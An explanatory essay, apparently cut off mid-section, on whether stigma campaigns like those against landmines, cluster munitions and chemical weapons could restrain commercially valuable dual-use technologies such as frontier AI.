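# Can stigmatization campaigns work against dual-use technologies with large commercial value?

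## What is a stigmatization campaign, and what is a dual-use technology?

A stigmatization campaign is an organised effort to attach moral disgrace to a thing or practice, so that those who use, make or finance it lose standing. Campaigners applied the method to anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s and later to cluster munitions, which scatter many smaller explosives over an area. Neither weapon had significant civilian use. Some dual-use technologies can do serious harm but also have useful applications that earn a great deal of money, and the most advanced AI systems are now the leading case. It is much less certain that stigma can restrain technologies like these.

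A film shot in Cambodia in 1995 showed a guerrilla opening a Chinese landmine that contained a chip made by Motorola, a large American electronics company. Motorola investigated, and in July 1996 it pledged to do whatever it reasonably could to avoid knowingly selling parts for anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) named 47 US companies that had made mines, their components or the systems that deliver them. Seventeen had renounced the work, seventeen declined in writing to do so, and thirteen sent no written reply. None of the 47 appeared to earn a significant share of its income from mines.

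Motorola could leave the mine trade with little effect on its accounts, but asking Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to drop its product would mean asking it to close. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company derives "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts that revenue at $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, against $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power, which are worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional.

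### Stigma, bans, taboos and regulation

The modern idea of stigma comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 defined it as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and clashes with what others expect a person of that type to be. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) extended the idea from individuals to states and described four steps by which others impose a stigma: they label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and take away status and discriminate. Her first case is Germany after the Second World War. The Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, discouraged his troops from any social contact with Germans, and the army did not relax its rule against speaking even to German children until June 1945.

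A legal ban differs from stigma because it is binding, and an inspector can enforce it even if no one feels disgust at the practice. Speeding, for example, is illegal almost everywhere, but drivers lose little respect for it. A practice can also be stigmatized before it is illegal. The United States had not banned the production of anti-personnel mines when the seventeen companies renounced it. A taboo is a prohibition so settled that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the immediate advantage, and almost no one does. Campaigners may hope to create a taboo, but many people may continue a stigmatized practice and put up with the disgrace.

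Ordinary regulation starts from the opposite judgement. A regulator who licenses pharmacies treats pharmacists as respectable people who must meet certain conditions. The article *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* also distinguishes stigma from reputation, status, celebrity and legitimacy. For example, a supplier known for late deliveries has a poor reputation and may lose customers, but nobody is ashamed to have worked there.

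### From disgrace to changed behaviour

A stigmatization campaign works in five steps, and it can fail at any of them. Someone attaches a label to the target, an audience accepts the label, the target loses standing with that audience, the loss of standing deprives the target of something it values, and the target changes its behaviour.

The labels that a campaign relies on can shift. Government and private reference works used to classify the Claymore, a mine that a soldier can set off remotely, as an anti-personnel landmine. As the movement against mines grew, the Pentagon began to call it a "command-detonated munition". Its manufacturer, Mohawk Electrical Systems, told Human Rights Watch that it would make only Claymores, which it did not regard as anti-personnel mines. Suppliers of resistors and capacitors similarly objected that they were not "mine producers" because they sold parts.

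An audience may also refuse the label, or the target may dispute that it applies. Adler-Nissen uses Goffman's phrase "audience of normals" for the group that tries to impose a stigma, and she stresses that this group often fails. Much depends on whether the target shares the norm behind the accusation. In her account, Germany came to accept its stigma and worked to overcome it, Austria agreed that deviance existed but denied being deviant, and Cuba turned the stigma into a source of pride. Companies respond in similar ways. Alliant Techsystems, apparently the largest recipient of US mine contracts, agreed with Human Rights Watch that mines were a terrible problem but insisted that its own mines had not contributed to it, which is close to Austria's response. Nomura Enterprise, a smaller supplier, deplored war but argued that the country had to be able to defend itself. That reply is harder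 for a campaigner to answer because it makes a competing moral claim.

A label can be accepted without its target losing standing. Adler-Nissen cites the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt observers think they are. The ranking affects where aid goes, but she does not count a label as full stigmatization until status loss and discrimination follow. Losing standing also hurts some states more than others. A poor country recovering from civil war may need outside approval to rebuild, whereas a very powerful state may feel able to ignore the shaming.

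The same is presumably true of rich and poor companies. Mine suppliers with little to lose could comply more easily, but they did not always do so. Alliant, which won $336 million in contracts for anti-personnel and anti-tank mines between 1985 and 1995, refused to renounce them. Raytheon also refused, even though it had already sold the small transistor business that once supplied mine makers. It explained that it did not generally make broad, formal renunciations of any line of business.

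The last step is the change in behaviour, where a campaign can succeed with its target and still fail to achieve its aim. Adler-Nissen raises the possibility that shaming Iran may merely entrench the government it is meant to weaken. In a market, another seller can replace the one that leaves. Human Rights Watch saw this risk and, in its *Recommendations*, asked competitors of the renouncing companies not to fill the gap, but it could not make them comply.

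### Who can withhold what

A campaign works through audiences that control something the target needs. Governments can refuse contracts, export licences, aid or diplomatic ties. Human Rights Watch proposed barring companies that would not renounce mine production from publicly funded mine-clearance contracts. Investors can withhold capital or vote their shares, and Human Rights Watch advised supporters either to buy stock and submit resolutions or to sell it and tell the company why. Other companies can refuse parts and services. Workers and researchers can refuse their labour, so Human Rights Watch also asked universities to draft codes of conduct for students and staff. Members of the public can stop buying a company's consumer goods, protest outside its headquarters, and press their elected representatives.

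The threat of stigma is sometimes enough to change what companies do. Before publishing its list, Human Rights Watch wrote to all 47 companies to announce a public initiative "aimed at stigmatizing companies" in the mine business. The seventeen companies that renounced future mine work did so before the list appeared, to avoid a loss of standing.

An audience is most useful to a campaign when it loses little by acting. Few shareholders in a refrigerator maker that also made mines would have missed the income from the mines. The situation in AI is more complicated. Yeni Şafak notes that Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. They could withhold a great deal, but doing so would hurt them in all three roles.

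### Framing and grafting

Campaigners try to win an audience over by choosing which features of a thing to emphasize, which political scientists call framing. Frames tend to work when they are simple, concrete and tied to bodily harm. Opponents of blinding laser weapons, for example, could point to an injury that everyone could imagine and most people dread. Human Rights Watch applied such a frame even to manufacturers of standard electronics, by pointing out that the same chips were used in American children's computers and in mines that might one day maim a child abroad.

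Grafting is a kind of framing in which campaigners tie a new issue to something their audience already condemns. Opponents of landmines compared them with weapons of mass destruction, because both kill without distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Once landmines were condemned too, opponents of cluster munitions could say that an unexploded bomblet is effectively a landmine.

Campaigners can transfer the stigma of an existing weapon to a new one only if the two are clearly alike. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them, have no typical shape and cause no characteristic wound. Their opponents call them "killer robots". The phrase is memorable but sounds like science fiction, and governments that oppose a ban can reply that no such weapons exist. Civilian uses add a further difficulty, because defenders of a dual-use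 technology can point to its benefits for civilians as well as to military need, which was the main argument for landmines.

### Stigma without a campaign

Some products come to disgust people without any campaign against them. The word "stigma" originally referred to the marks the ancient Greeks put on people they considered immoral or dangerous, a practice that Kunreuther and Slovic (1999), in *Coping with Stigma*, describe as a form of risk management. Risk researchers have since extended the word to technologies, places and products that seem unduly dangerous. For this use, Kunreuther and Slovic cite *Technological Stigma*, a 1995 article by Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Slovic. Technological stigma, in this sense, is the avoidance of a product that people see as tainted. It usually starts with an accident, a discovery of pollution or an act of sabotage, and the news media spread it.

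The best-known case began in the spring of 1989, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical that apple growers used to regulate the fruit's growth, could cause cancer. Millions of people stopped buying apples. *Stigma Happens* (Slovic, Flynn and Gregory, 1994) reports that wholesale prices fell by about a third and that growers' revenues fell by over $100 million, roughly a tenth of the 1989 total. The evidence against Alar was thin. It came from animals given extremely high doses, and no study of human populations had shown the chemical to be a carcinogen. Evidently a product does not have to be dangerous to be stigmatized. Intent to harm the producers may not be necessary either, since Kunreuther and Slovic suspect that CBS wanted the US Environmental Protection Agency to act against the chemical and did not mean to hurt the growers.

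This differs from the campaign against landmines. Shoppers avoided apples to protect themselves and their families, and they could do so without thinking apple growers wicked. The damage also extended to the whole crop, but it was limited because growers could give up Alar and go on selling apples. Alar was a separable target, meaning a part, purpose or use of a technology that people can condemn while the rest stays legal and respectable. Without such a target, the stigma may spread to an entire industry. Kunreuther and Slovic argue that even a well-contained reactor accident might cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because public reaction could shut down nuclear power.

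They think this can be rational. In their view, a restaurant with lax hygiene deserves its stigma, and the fear of being stigmatized may keep other restaurants clean. They worry about cases where the response far exceeds the threat.

### Dual use, frontier AI and superintelligence

A dual-use technology has military or other harmful uses as well as civilian or beneficial ones. Almost anything qualifies if one looks far enough up the supply chain. A finished anti-personnel mine has one purpose, but it is made from materials and parts that have many other uses. An Italian mine maker bought plastic powder and synthetic rubber components from General Electric, enough for 1.6 million anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch found that many of the electronic parts in American mines could also be used in pagers and refrigerators.

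Dual use is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on how much of a technology's value is civilian, how much work it takes to turn the civilian product into the harmful one, whether outsiders can tell the two apart, and how widely armies and businesses both rely on the technology. Under its pledge, Motorola would keep selling chips but would not knowingly sell them for use in mines. How well such a pledge works depends on how much the seller knows about its buyers, and Vishay, another component maker, said it often did not know who the end customer was.

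Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models in this category change quickly. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

Superintelligence means AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it, so a campaign against it condemns the goal of building it, whereas a campaign against frontier AI condemns products that people already use at work.

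### What counts as success

A campaign can succeed in four ways: states may conclude a treaty, states outside the treaty may still hold back, companies may leave the business, and potential users may refrain from using the technology.

These do not always occur together, and a campaign may get credit for an outcome it did not cause. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that by 2000, nineteen US companies had renounced mine work and the country had produced no anti-personnel mines since 1996, even though the government had neither banned nor suspended production. Naming the companies cannot by itself explain the halt, because the last large contracts had run out in late 1996, before the list of companies appeared, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more mines until at least 2004.

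Slovic and colleagues faced the same difficulty when arguing that stigma could do harm, in a dispute over a proposed nuclear-waste repository in Nevada. A critic named Metz observed that the Las Vegas economy had kept growing despite the plan. Slovic and colleagues replied that growth alone proved nothing, because nobody had worked out how the city would have fared without the plan. Their reply is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who credits stigma when a weapon falls out of use.

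With a dual-use technology, success also depends on what campaigners condemned. A company that ends one use of an AI model and keeps selling the model has done what a campaign against that use asked, but it has conceded very little to a campaign against building the model at all.

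## Why did stigma work against landmines and cluster munitions, and is it holding?

In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Anti-personnel mines were then among the most common weapons in the world. Five years later 122 states signed a treaty banning them, and in 2008 a second campaign won a similar treaty against cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China opposed both. Member states report on their own compliance once a year, but no inspectors check them, so compliance depends largely on NGOs that publicly name offenders. Production and trade shrank for about twenty-five years, even in some countries that refused to join. Since 2023 several governments have returned to one weapon or the other, most of them because of the war in Ukraine.

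### How campaigners turned opinion against landmines

The campaign against landmines grew out of aid work. As the proxy wars of the Cold War ended, charities moved into Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan to help with reconstruction and found farmland full of mines, as Petrova recounts in *Humanitarian Arms Control I* (2025). By one estimate, mines killed or injured around 26,000 people a year in the 1990s, about half of them children. Surgeons and fieldworkers had seen the amputations and soon knew more about the problem than most defence ministries. When governments began to negotiate, survivors took part in the talks.

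The campaigners also had a legal argument. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already prohibited attacks that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, argued that mines make such distinctions impossible because, once the soldier who laid one has walked away, a grandmother collecting firewood can set it off as easily as another soldier can. Williams conceded that laying the mine might be justifiable on the day of the battle, but she objected that it stays armed after the war is over.

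Because of that concession, the campaigners did not have to argue with generals about tactics. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, calls their method "immanent critique", which means judging an institution by the principles it already professes. Armies said they protected civilians, so campaigners showed them what their mines did to civilians.

This shifted the burden of proof to governments that wanted to keep mines, which now had to show that the weapons did no serious humanitarian harm and that armies could not do without them. Petrova credits this observation partly to Richard Price, who studied the campaign in his 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights*. Armies could easily show that mines were useful for protecting anti-tank mines, defending their own positions and steering an enemy towards places where soldiers could fire on him, but it was much harder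 to show that no other weapon or tactic could do the same.

Cost was another reason to seek a complete ban. The simplest mines sold for as little as three dollars, while clearing them was slow and expensive, so clearance alone could never catch up with new use. Campaigners wanted to cut off the supply and to stigmatize mines enough that fighters would hesitate to use the ones they already had.

### Negotiating without the opponents

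The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, was the obvious place to negotiate. NGOs persuaded France to request a review conference, and in May 1996 the members agreed on stricter rules that banned mines detectors cannot find and required armies to record their minefields. A complete ban was out of reach because any member could block it.

Several governments had meanwhile acted alone. Belgium had banned anti-personnel mines domestically in March 1995, and others had stopped exporting or using them. In October 1996 Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa and announced that it would work for a total ban. Delegations finished the treaty text in September 1997. States that opposed a ban could stay away but could no longer block it, and supporters accepted that most of the largest military powers would not join.

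The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear. The definition covers mines set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It excludes anti-vehicle mines and remotely detonated mines such as the Claymore. Petrova regards the exclusion of anti-vehicle mines as the treaty's only concession to military requirements.

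### Extending the stigma to cluster munitions

Critics tried to restrict cluster munitions after the Vietnam War, arguing mainly that the weapons inflicted multiple wounds on soldiers. When they also called the weapons indiscriminate, American and British government experts disputed the claim, and the subject dropped off the diplomatic agenda. In the early 1990s NGOs decided to concentrate on landmines alone. They took up cluster munitions again after wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and especially after Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in 2006.

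By then, campaigners could build on the landmine ban. Between 5 and 40 percent of the bomblets in a cluster munition fail to explode on landing, and campaigners likened these duds to landmines. The comparison was effective, but it risked implying that duds were the whole problem, which manufacturers could offer to fix by building bomblets that failed less often. In April 2003, an American newspaper headline cited by Petrova described the arms maker Textron as "making a more humane bomb". Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia all wanted to ban only the older types with high failure rates.

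Campaigners answered in two ways. In 2007 Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern published a study of fairly modern bomblets that Israel had fired into Lebanon. Only 1 to 2 percent of these bomblets were supposed to fail, but the study estimated that close to 10 percent did in the field. Campaigners also gave more weight to harm during the attack itself, which better fuses would not prevent, since the bomblets from a single munition can cover an area the size of a football field.

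The negotiations followed the Ottawa pattern. The consensus forum failed to agree on talks in November 2006, Norway announced a separate process, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. They had agreed to judge munitions by whether they caused "unacceptable harm", so governments that hoped to keep some types had to prove those types harmless enough, and they failed. In Petrova's account, they were trapped by the language they had accepted. Britain, France and the Netherlands gave up every cluster munition they possessed, including recent purchases. The convention exempts only munitions that meet all five of its conditions, which include having fewer than ten bomblets, each able to detect and engage a single target. It bans even the American CBU-97, whose bomblets carry sensors to find vehicles.

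### What the treaties achieved

The campaigns publish a yearly report on each weapon. The figures below come from summaries of the 2026 editions in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), and in Mines Action Canada (2026).

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | more than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million bomblets |
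| States outside the treaty that produce the weapon or keep the option | 15 | 18 |
| Recorded deaths and injuries in 2025 | 6,929 (includes other explosive remnants) | 1,063 |

The destruction of stocks is the clearest success, because a government that has destroyed its mines cannot easily reverse its decision in a crisis. The effect on producers was also large. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by 2023, according to Petrova, twelve were left, and only five of those seemed to be actively producing. Former manufacturers such as Belgium, France, Italy and the United Kingdom joined the treaty. Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all but Argentina have joined the convention.

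Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The 1990s figure of 26,000 a year was an estimate, whereas the 6,929 for 2025 is a count of known cases, so the true fall may be smaller than it looks. The yearly total also depends heavily on where people live and travel. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half to 1,602 because civilians returned to mined land after the government fell. Those people stepped on devices laid years earlier, so the rise is weak evidence of how armies regard mines today.

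Casualties from cluster munitions are more closely linked to current use. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) puts the rise in casualties in 2025 at nearly 240 percent, which implies about 315 the year before. Ukraine recorded at least 927 of the 1,063 casualties in 2025. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the convention, and Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any member state since 2008. Cluster munitions were used in an attack in northern Mali in May 2026. Mali is a member, but several forces are fighting there and nobody has established which one used them.

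This is a good record, but it does not prove that membership caused the restraint. The governments that joined may have been those that expected to need the weapons least.

### Restraint outside the treaties

States that never joined the treaties are a better test of stigma, because they have no legal duty to comply. In *Norms without the Great Powers*, a 2015 article on the mine ban, Adam Bower argues that once most countries treat a weapon as illegitimate, even a powerful country outside the treaty faces criticism at home and friction with its allies if it uses the weapon.

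For two decades the United States seemed to confirm this. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it produced no new ones and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. Petrova adds that American forces used cluster munitions only once after 2003, in a 2009 attack in Yemen that Washington never acknowledged. She writes that Israel last used them in 2006, although it continued to fight after that.

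Other non-members showed signs of embarrassment too. Estonia, Finland, Poland and Romania stayed out of the cluster munition treaty but promised not to use the weapons outside their own territory. In June 2025 Israel, also a non-member, accused Iran of firing a missile with a cluster warhead (UN News, 2025). The accusation would have had little point unless the audience disapproved of the weapon.

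Another explanation for the American record, however, is that the United States had little need for mines. It had many other weapons, and it spent most of those years fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, where minefields would have been of little help. American policy on mines was also never settled. In 1994 President Clinton called for their eventual elimination, but he later stayed out of the treaty because he wanted them for the defence of South Korea. In 2020, according to FCNL (2022), a Quaker lobbying group, the Trump administration allowed the armed forces to develop and produce mines, and in 2022 President Biden largely reversed this.

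The war in Ukraine tested whether the stigma would hold. In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Kyiv, and the transfers continued despite an outcry. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* (2025) counts at least seven by October 2024. In November 2024 the Biden administration decided to send anti-personnel mines as well. According to Petrova, this ended a worldwide halt in the mine trade that had lasted since the mid-1990s.

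The second Trump administration went further. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in December 2025 permitting anti-personnel mines in any conflict zone. That month the United States also voted for the first time against the yearly United Nations resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty. Only Russia joined it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. One of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, a member of the treaty.

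It is unclear whether American forces have themselves used banned mines again. Photographs from southern Iran in March 2026 seem to show mines from the Gator system, which scatters mines from aircraft and can hold both anti-tank and anti-personnel types. The experts cited by Common Dreams could identify only anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover.

The earlier restraint was probably real, since two administrations chose to promise it. But it rested on presidential policy, so a later president or his defence secretary could easily undo it.

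### The money

The market for landmines and cluster munitions was never large. No reliable world total seems to exist for either weapon, but Poland's plan to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines gives a rough sense of scale. At three dollars each, the old price of the simplest type, they would cost about $45 million, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Modern mines will certainly cost more, but even at ten times the price, the order would equal only about five days of that revenue.

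Campaigners also made this small business harder to finance. The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to assist anyone in making the weapons, and NGOs argued that investing in a manufacturer counts as assistance. They then pressed banks and pension funds to sell their holdings. By 2018, Petrova reports, 48 financial institutions had thorough policies against investing in cluster munition makers, and another 62 had policies with loopholes. Dropping a few arms companies was easier for a fund than leaving a whole civilian industry would be.

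Several producers did stop, and Petrova attributes this to rising political and economic costs. The best-known is Textron, which also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters. In August 2016 it announced that it would end production of its sensor-fuzed weapon, the last cluster munition still made in the United States. Textron cited falling orders and said that the political climate had made it difficult to get government approval for the foreign sales on which the weapon depended. It did not mention shame or pressure from investors. If stigma contributed to the decision, it did so mainly by influencing the officials and legislators who had to approve exports.

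A new customer can lead a company to resume making cluster munitions. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of these weapons had stopped producing them. Mines Action Canada reports that the US Department of Defense signed a three-year contract for new ones in September 2025, and that Israeli production resumed.

### Did states give up only what they did not need?

Sceptics have long argued that governments ban weapons only when the weapons have little military value. A 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross may seem to confirm this. It examined how armies had used anti-personnel mines in past conflicts and concluded that the mines' "limited military utility" was far outweighed by their human cost. A sceptic can accept that finding and attribute the treaty's success to the mines' limited utility.

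Petrova rejects this view, arguing that the low estimate of the mine's value was partly a result of the campaign. In this account, military commanders and arms control diplomats decided among themselves what a weapon was worth until NGOs brought the question into public debate. Officers then had to produce evidence, and claims that had gone unchallenged for decades turned out to be weak.

Cluster munitions are harder for the sceptic to explain. Governments thought them more useful than landmines, and the humanitarian problem was smaller. British and Dutch forces used them in Kosovo in 1999, and British forces used them again in Iraq in 2003. In 2008 both countries agreed to destroy their stocks.

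But members gave up less than it appears. Article 21 of the convention allows them to take part in military operations even with non-members that might use cluster munitions. NGOs criticized this provision, which let Britain and the Netherlands renounce the weapon and still fight beside the United States, which kept its own. The countries that valued cluster munitions most, including Russia, China, India and Israel, never joined.

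The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the objection. Governments gave up weapons that had real uses, but they did so when they believed they could manage without them. That belief was easy to hold in Europe in 1997, soon after the Cold War, or in 2008. It depended on how threatened a country felt, and some felt far more threatened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

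### The withdrawals

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so, and 47 countries condemned the decision. Within months Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had all begun to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which no state had left before. All five are next to or near Russia, and they cited the security situation in their region. Unlike Lithuania, the other four had never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

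Some of these countries are now rearming. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to get its mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028. Human Rights Watch already lists Poland, along with India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, among the countries that appear to be producing or developing mines.

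Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Treaty for as long as it is fighting Russia, which has laid mines on a very large scale. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty does not permit this and that Ukraine remains fully bound. Ukraine has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, some 3D-printed and some dropped by drones. This is the most serious breach so far because it comes from a member state that many other members are arming.

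### Stigma under threat

These governments considered mines openly, and several then placed orders or announced production plans. A taboo would have kept them from seriously considering mines at all. More than thirty years of campaigning had made landmines disgraceful in most of the world, but a frightened government could still weigh that disgrace against other concerns. The benefits of mines were modest, since they can slow an invading army but few people think they can stop one, and they earned these countries almost nothing. A technology that promised a decisive advantage, or a large part of national income, would put far more pressure on the same kind of norm.

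Public attitudes changed along with those of governments. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School interviewed fourteen campaigners for *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide that describes a public that fears war and has therefore become more receptive to national security arguments and less interested in protecting civilians. It also notes that some European states tolerate arms transfers to Ukraine that they would oppose elsewhere, which people in parts of the Global South regard as hypocrisy. Stigma works only if someone is willing to treat the offender worse, and few European governments want to punish Ukraine or Poland.

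Campaigners also fear that each departure makes the next one easier. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs both campaigns, warned in a Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) statement that Lithuania's decision had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty and could have a wider "domino effect". That is plausible because the second country to leave attracts less attention than the first. But the five countries share a dangerous neighbour and might have left at about the same time even without an example to follow.

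Fear of Russia does not fully explain which states leave. Norway also borders Russia but remains in both treaties. It hosted the final negotiations on landmines and started those on cluster munitions, so leaving would mean repudiating its own work. Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty during a conflict. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the United Nations resolution on cluster munitions, including 25 that were not members of the convention. At the review conference in September 2026, ICBL-CMC, the joint organisation of the two campaigns, reported that states had condemned any use of the weapons and that Thailand had admitted using them in its border conflict with Cambodia.

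The stigma has thus weakened most among countries that feel directly threatened and the allies who arm them. The Harvard guide advises campaigners to win such governments back by arguing that disarmament also serves national security, since a ban keeps terrible weapons out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument can work when both countries have joined the treaty, but it is unlikely to persuade Finland or Poland, because Russia never signed the Mine Ban Treaty and is using mines in Ukraine.

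## How were chemical weapons banned while the chemical industry kept its products?

Poison gas is the clearest case of a stigma that covers one use of a profitable technology. All but four members of the United Nations have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons completely and allows inspections of civilian factories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, puts the value of the chemical industry's products at $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year. Some chemical factories make phosgene, a gas that killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

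### Gas before the treaty

In 1899, before any army had a usable gas weapon, governments meeting at The Hague promised not to fire projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gas". The promise bound only the states that accepted it, and only in wars with one another. It also covered only projectiles. When Germany carried out the first large gas attack, near Ypres in April 1915, its troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. Britain and France soon used gas too. By the usual estimate, gas had killed about 90,000 people by 1918 and injured around a million more.

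The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, regardless of how they were delivered. But Vaynman and Volpe consider it closer to a promise not to use the weapons first. States kept the right to produce them and retaliate with them, and nobody checked compliance.

The Geneva Protocol placed no limits on chemical companies, but American chemists still opposed it. In 1926 the American Chemical Society, veterans' groups and the army's Chemical Warfare Service helped keep the Senate from approving it, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. The industry therefore changed its position when it later supported the much stricter Chemical Weapons Convention.

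### Why gas became disgraceful

Shells and bayonets also cause terrible wounds, so it is not obvious why gas in particular came to stand for barbarism. The article *Poison weapons taboo* collects several answers. Michael Mandelbaum suggested in 1981 that humans have an "inbred aversion to toxic substances", which would have helped their ancestors survive. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon thought the taboo's origins were "deep and ultimately mysterious".

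Richard Price, who later studied the landmine campaign, argued from the mid-1990s that the taboo on gas came from history rather than from the nature of the weapon. In his account, it arose partly because those in power wanted to exclude a weapon they could not defend against. Accident also played a part. The Hague declaration had already put gas in a separate category, so critics could say that the attack at Ypres broke the spirit of the declaration even though it escaped the wording. No earlier declaration had singled out the tank, another new weapon of the war. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a programme on American history, adds that some people once defended gas as more humane than bayonets or shells. Hardly anyone makes that argument now, but it was once respectable, which suggests that disgust at gas is not simply instinctive.

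The main rival explanation is that armies had little use for gas and feared retaliation. Vaynman and Volpe note that even in the First World War, specialised units handled gas and used it mainly to overcome trench defences. Its military uses remained narrow in later decades, although chemists developed far deadlier compounds. Wind could blow gas back over the attacker, and masks protected trained troops. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe held large stocks and neither used them on the battlefield, as deterrence would predict. The exceptions also fit this explanation, since Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China against opponents who could not easily reply in kind.

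However, deterrence cannot explain everything. The United States did not use gas against Japanese island garrisons late in the war, when Japan had little ability to retaliate. Stigma may also have reduced the military value of gas, because officers who never expected permission to use it had little reason to train with it. Both explanations are probably partly right. But the sceptics are right that the stigma against gas seldom had to overcome strong military demand, which is important when comparing gas with other technologies.

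### How civilian factories came into the negotiations

Governments began to negotiate a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1980. Western states, led by the United States, insisted on inspections inside each country, and the Soviet Union accepted this in 1987. Negotiators then turned to the civilian chemical industry, because a country could make the weapons in an ordinary factory.

A factory that makes chemical weapons looks much like any other from outside. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Plants that make many products use similar equipment whether the products are lethal or harmless. Inspectors therefore had to go inside and take samples, but governments worried that the inspectors would also see military sites unrelated to chemical weapons, and companies feared losing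 trade secrets. American officials also had to consider constitutional limits on searches of private property.

Negotiators finished the treaty in 1992, and governments began to sign it in January 1993. It took effect in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The treaty now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside it.

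### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators defined a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, because a list of forbidden chemicals would have missed new compounds and outlawed common ones with important uses. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The same rule, called the general purpose criterion, covers precursors, the chemicals from which others are made.

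The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Everything else is banned. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on a disarmament website, describes prohibition as the treaty's default. A government therefore cannot avoid the ban by inventing a compound unknown to the negotiators. It also cannot avoid the ban by storing toxic chemicals and empty shells separately, because each component of a chemical weapon counts as a weapon by itself.

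The second half of the criterion matters because intent is hard to prove. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a small amount of a nerve agent, but it cannot plausibly need several tonnes. Inspectors can compare the amount they find with the stated purpose without knowing what the owner intends.

Under the criterion, whether tear gas counts as a chemical weapon depends on how it is used. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a state may legally hold tear gas and let its police use it against rioters, provided it declares which types it has. If soldiers use the same gas as a method of warfare, it is a chemical weapon.

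### Three lists of chemicals

The criterion determines what is illegal, but inspectors also need to know where to look, so the treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the reasons for placing a chemical on each schedule and states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

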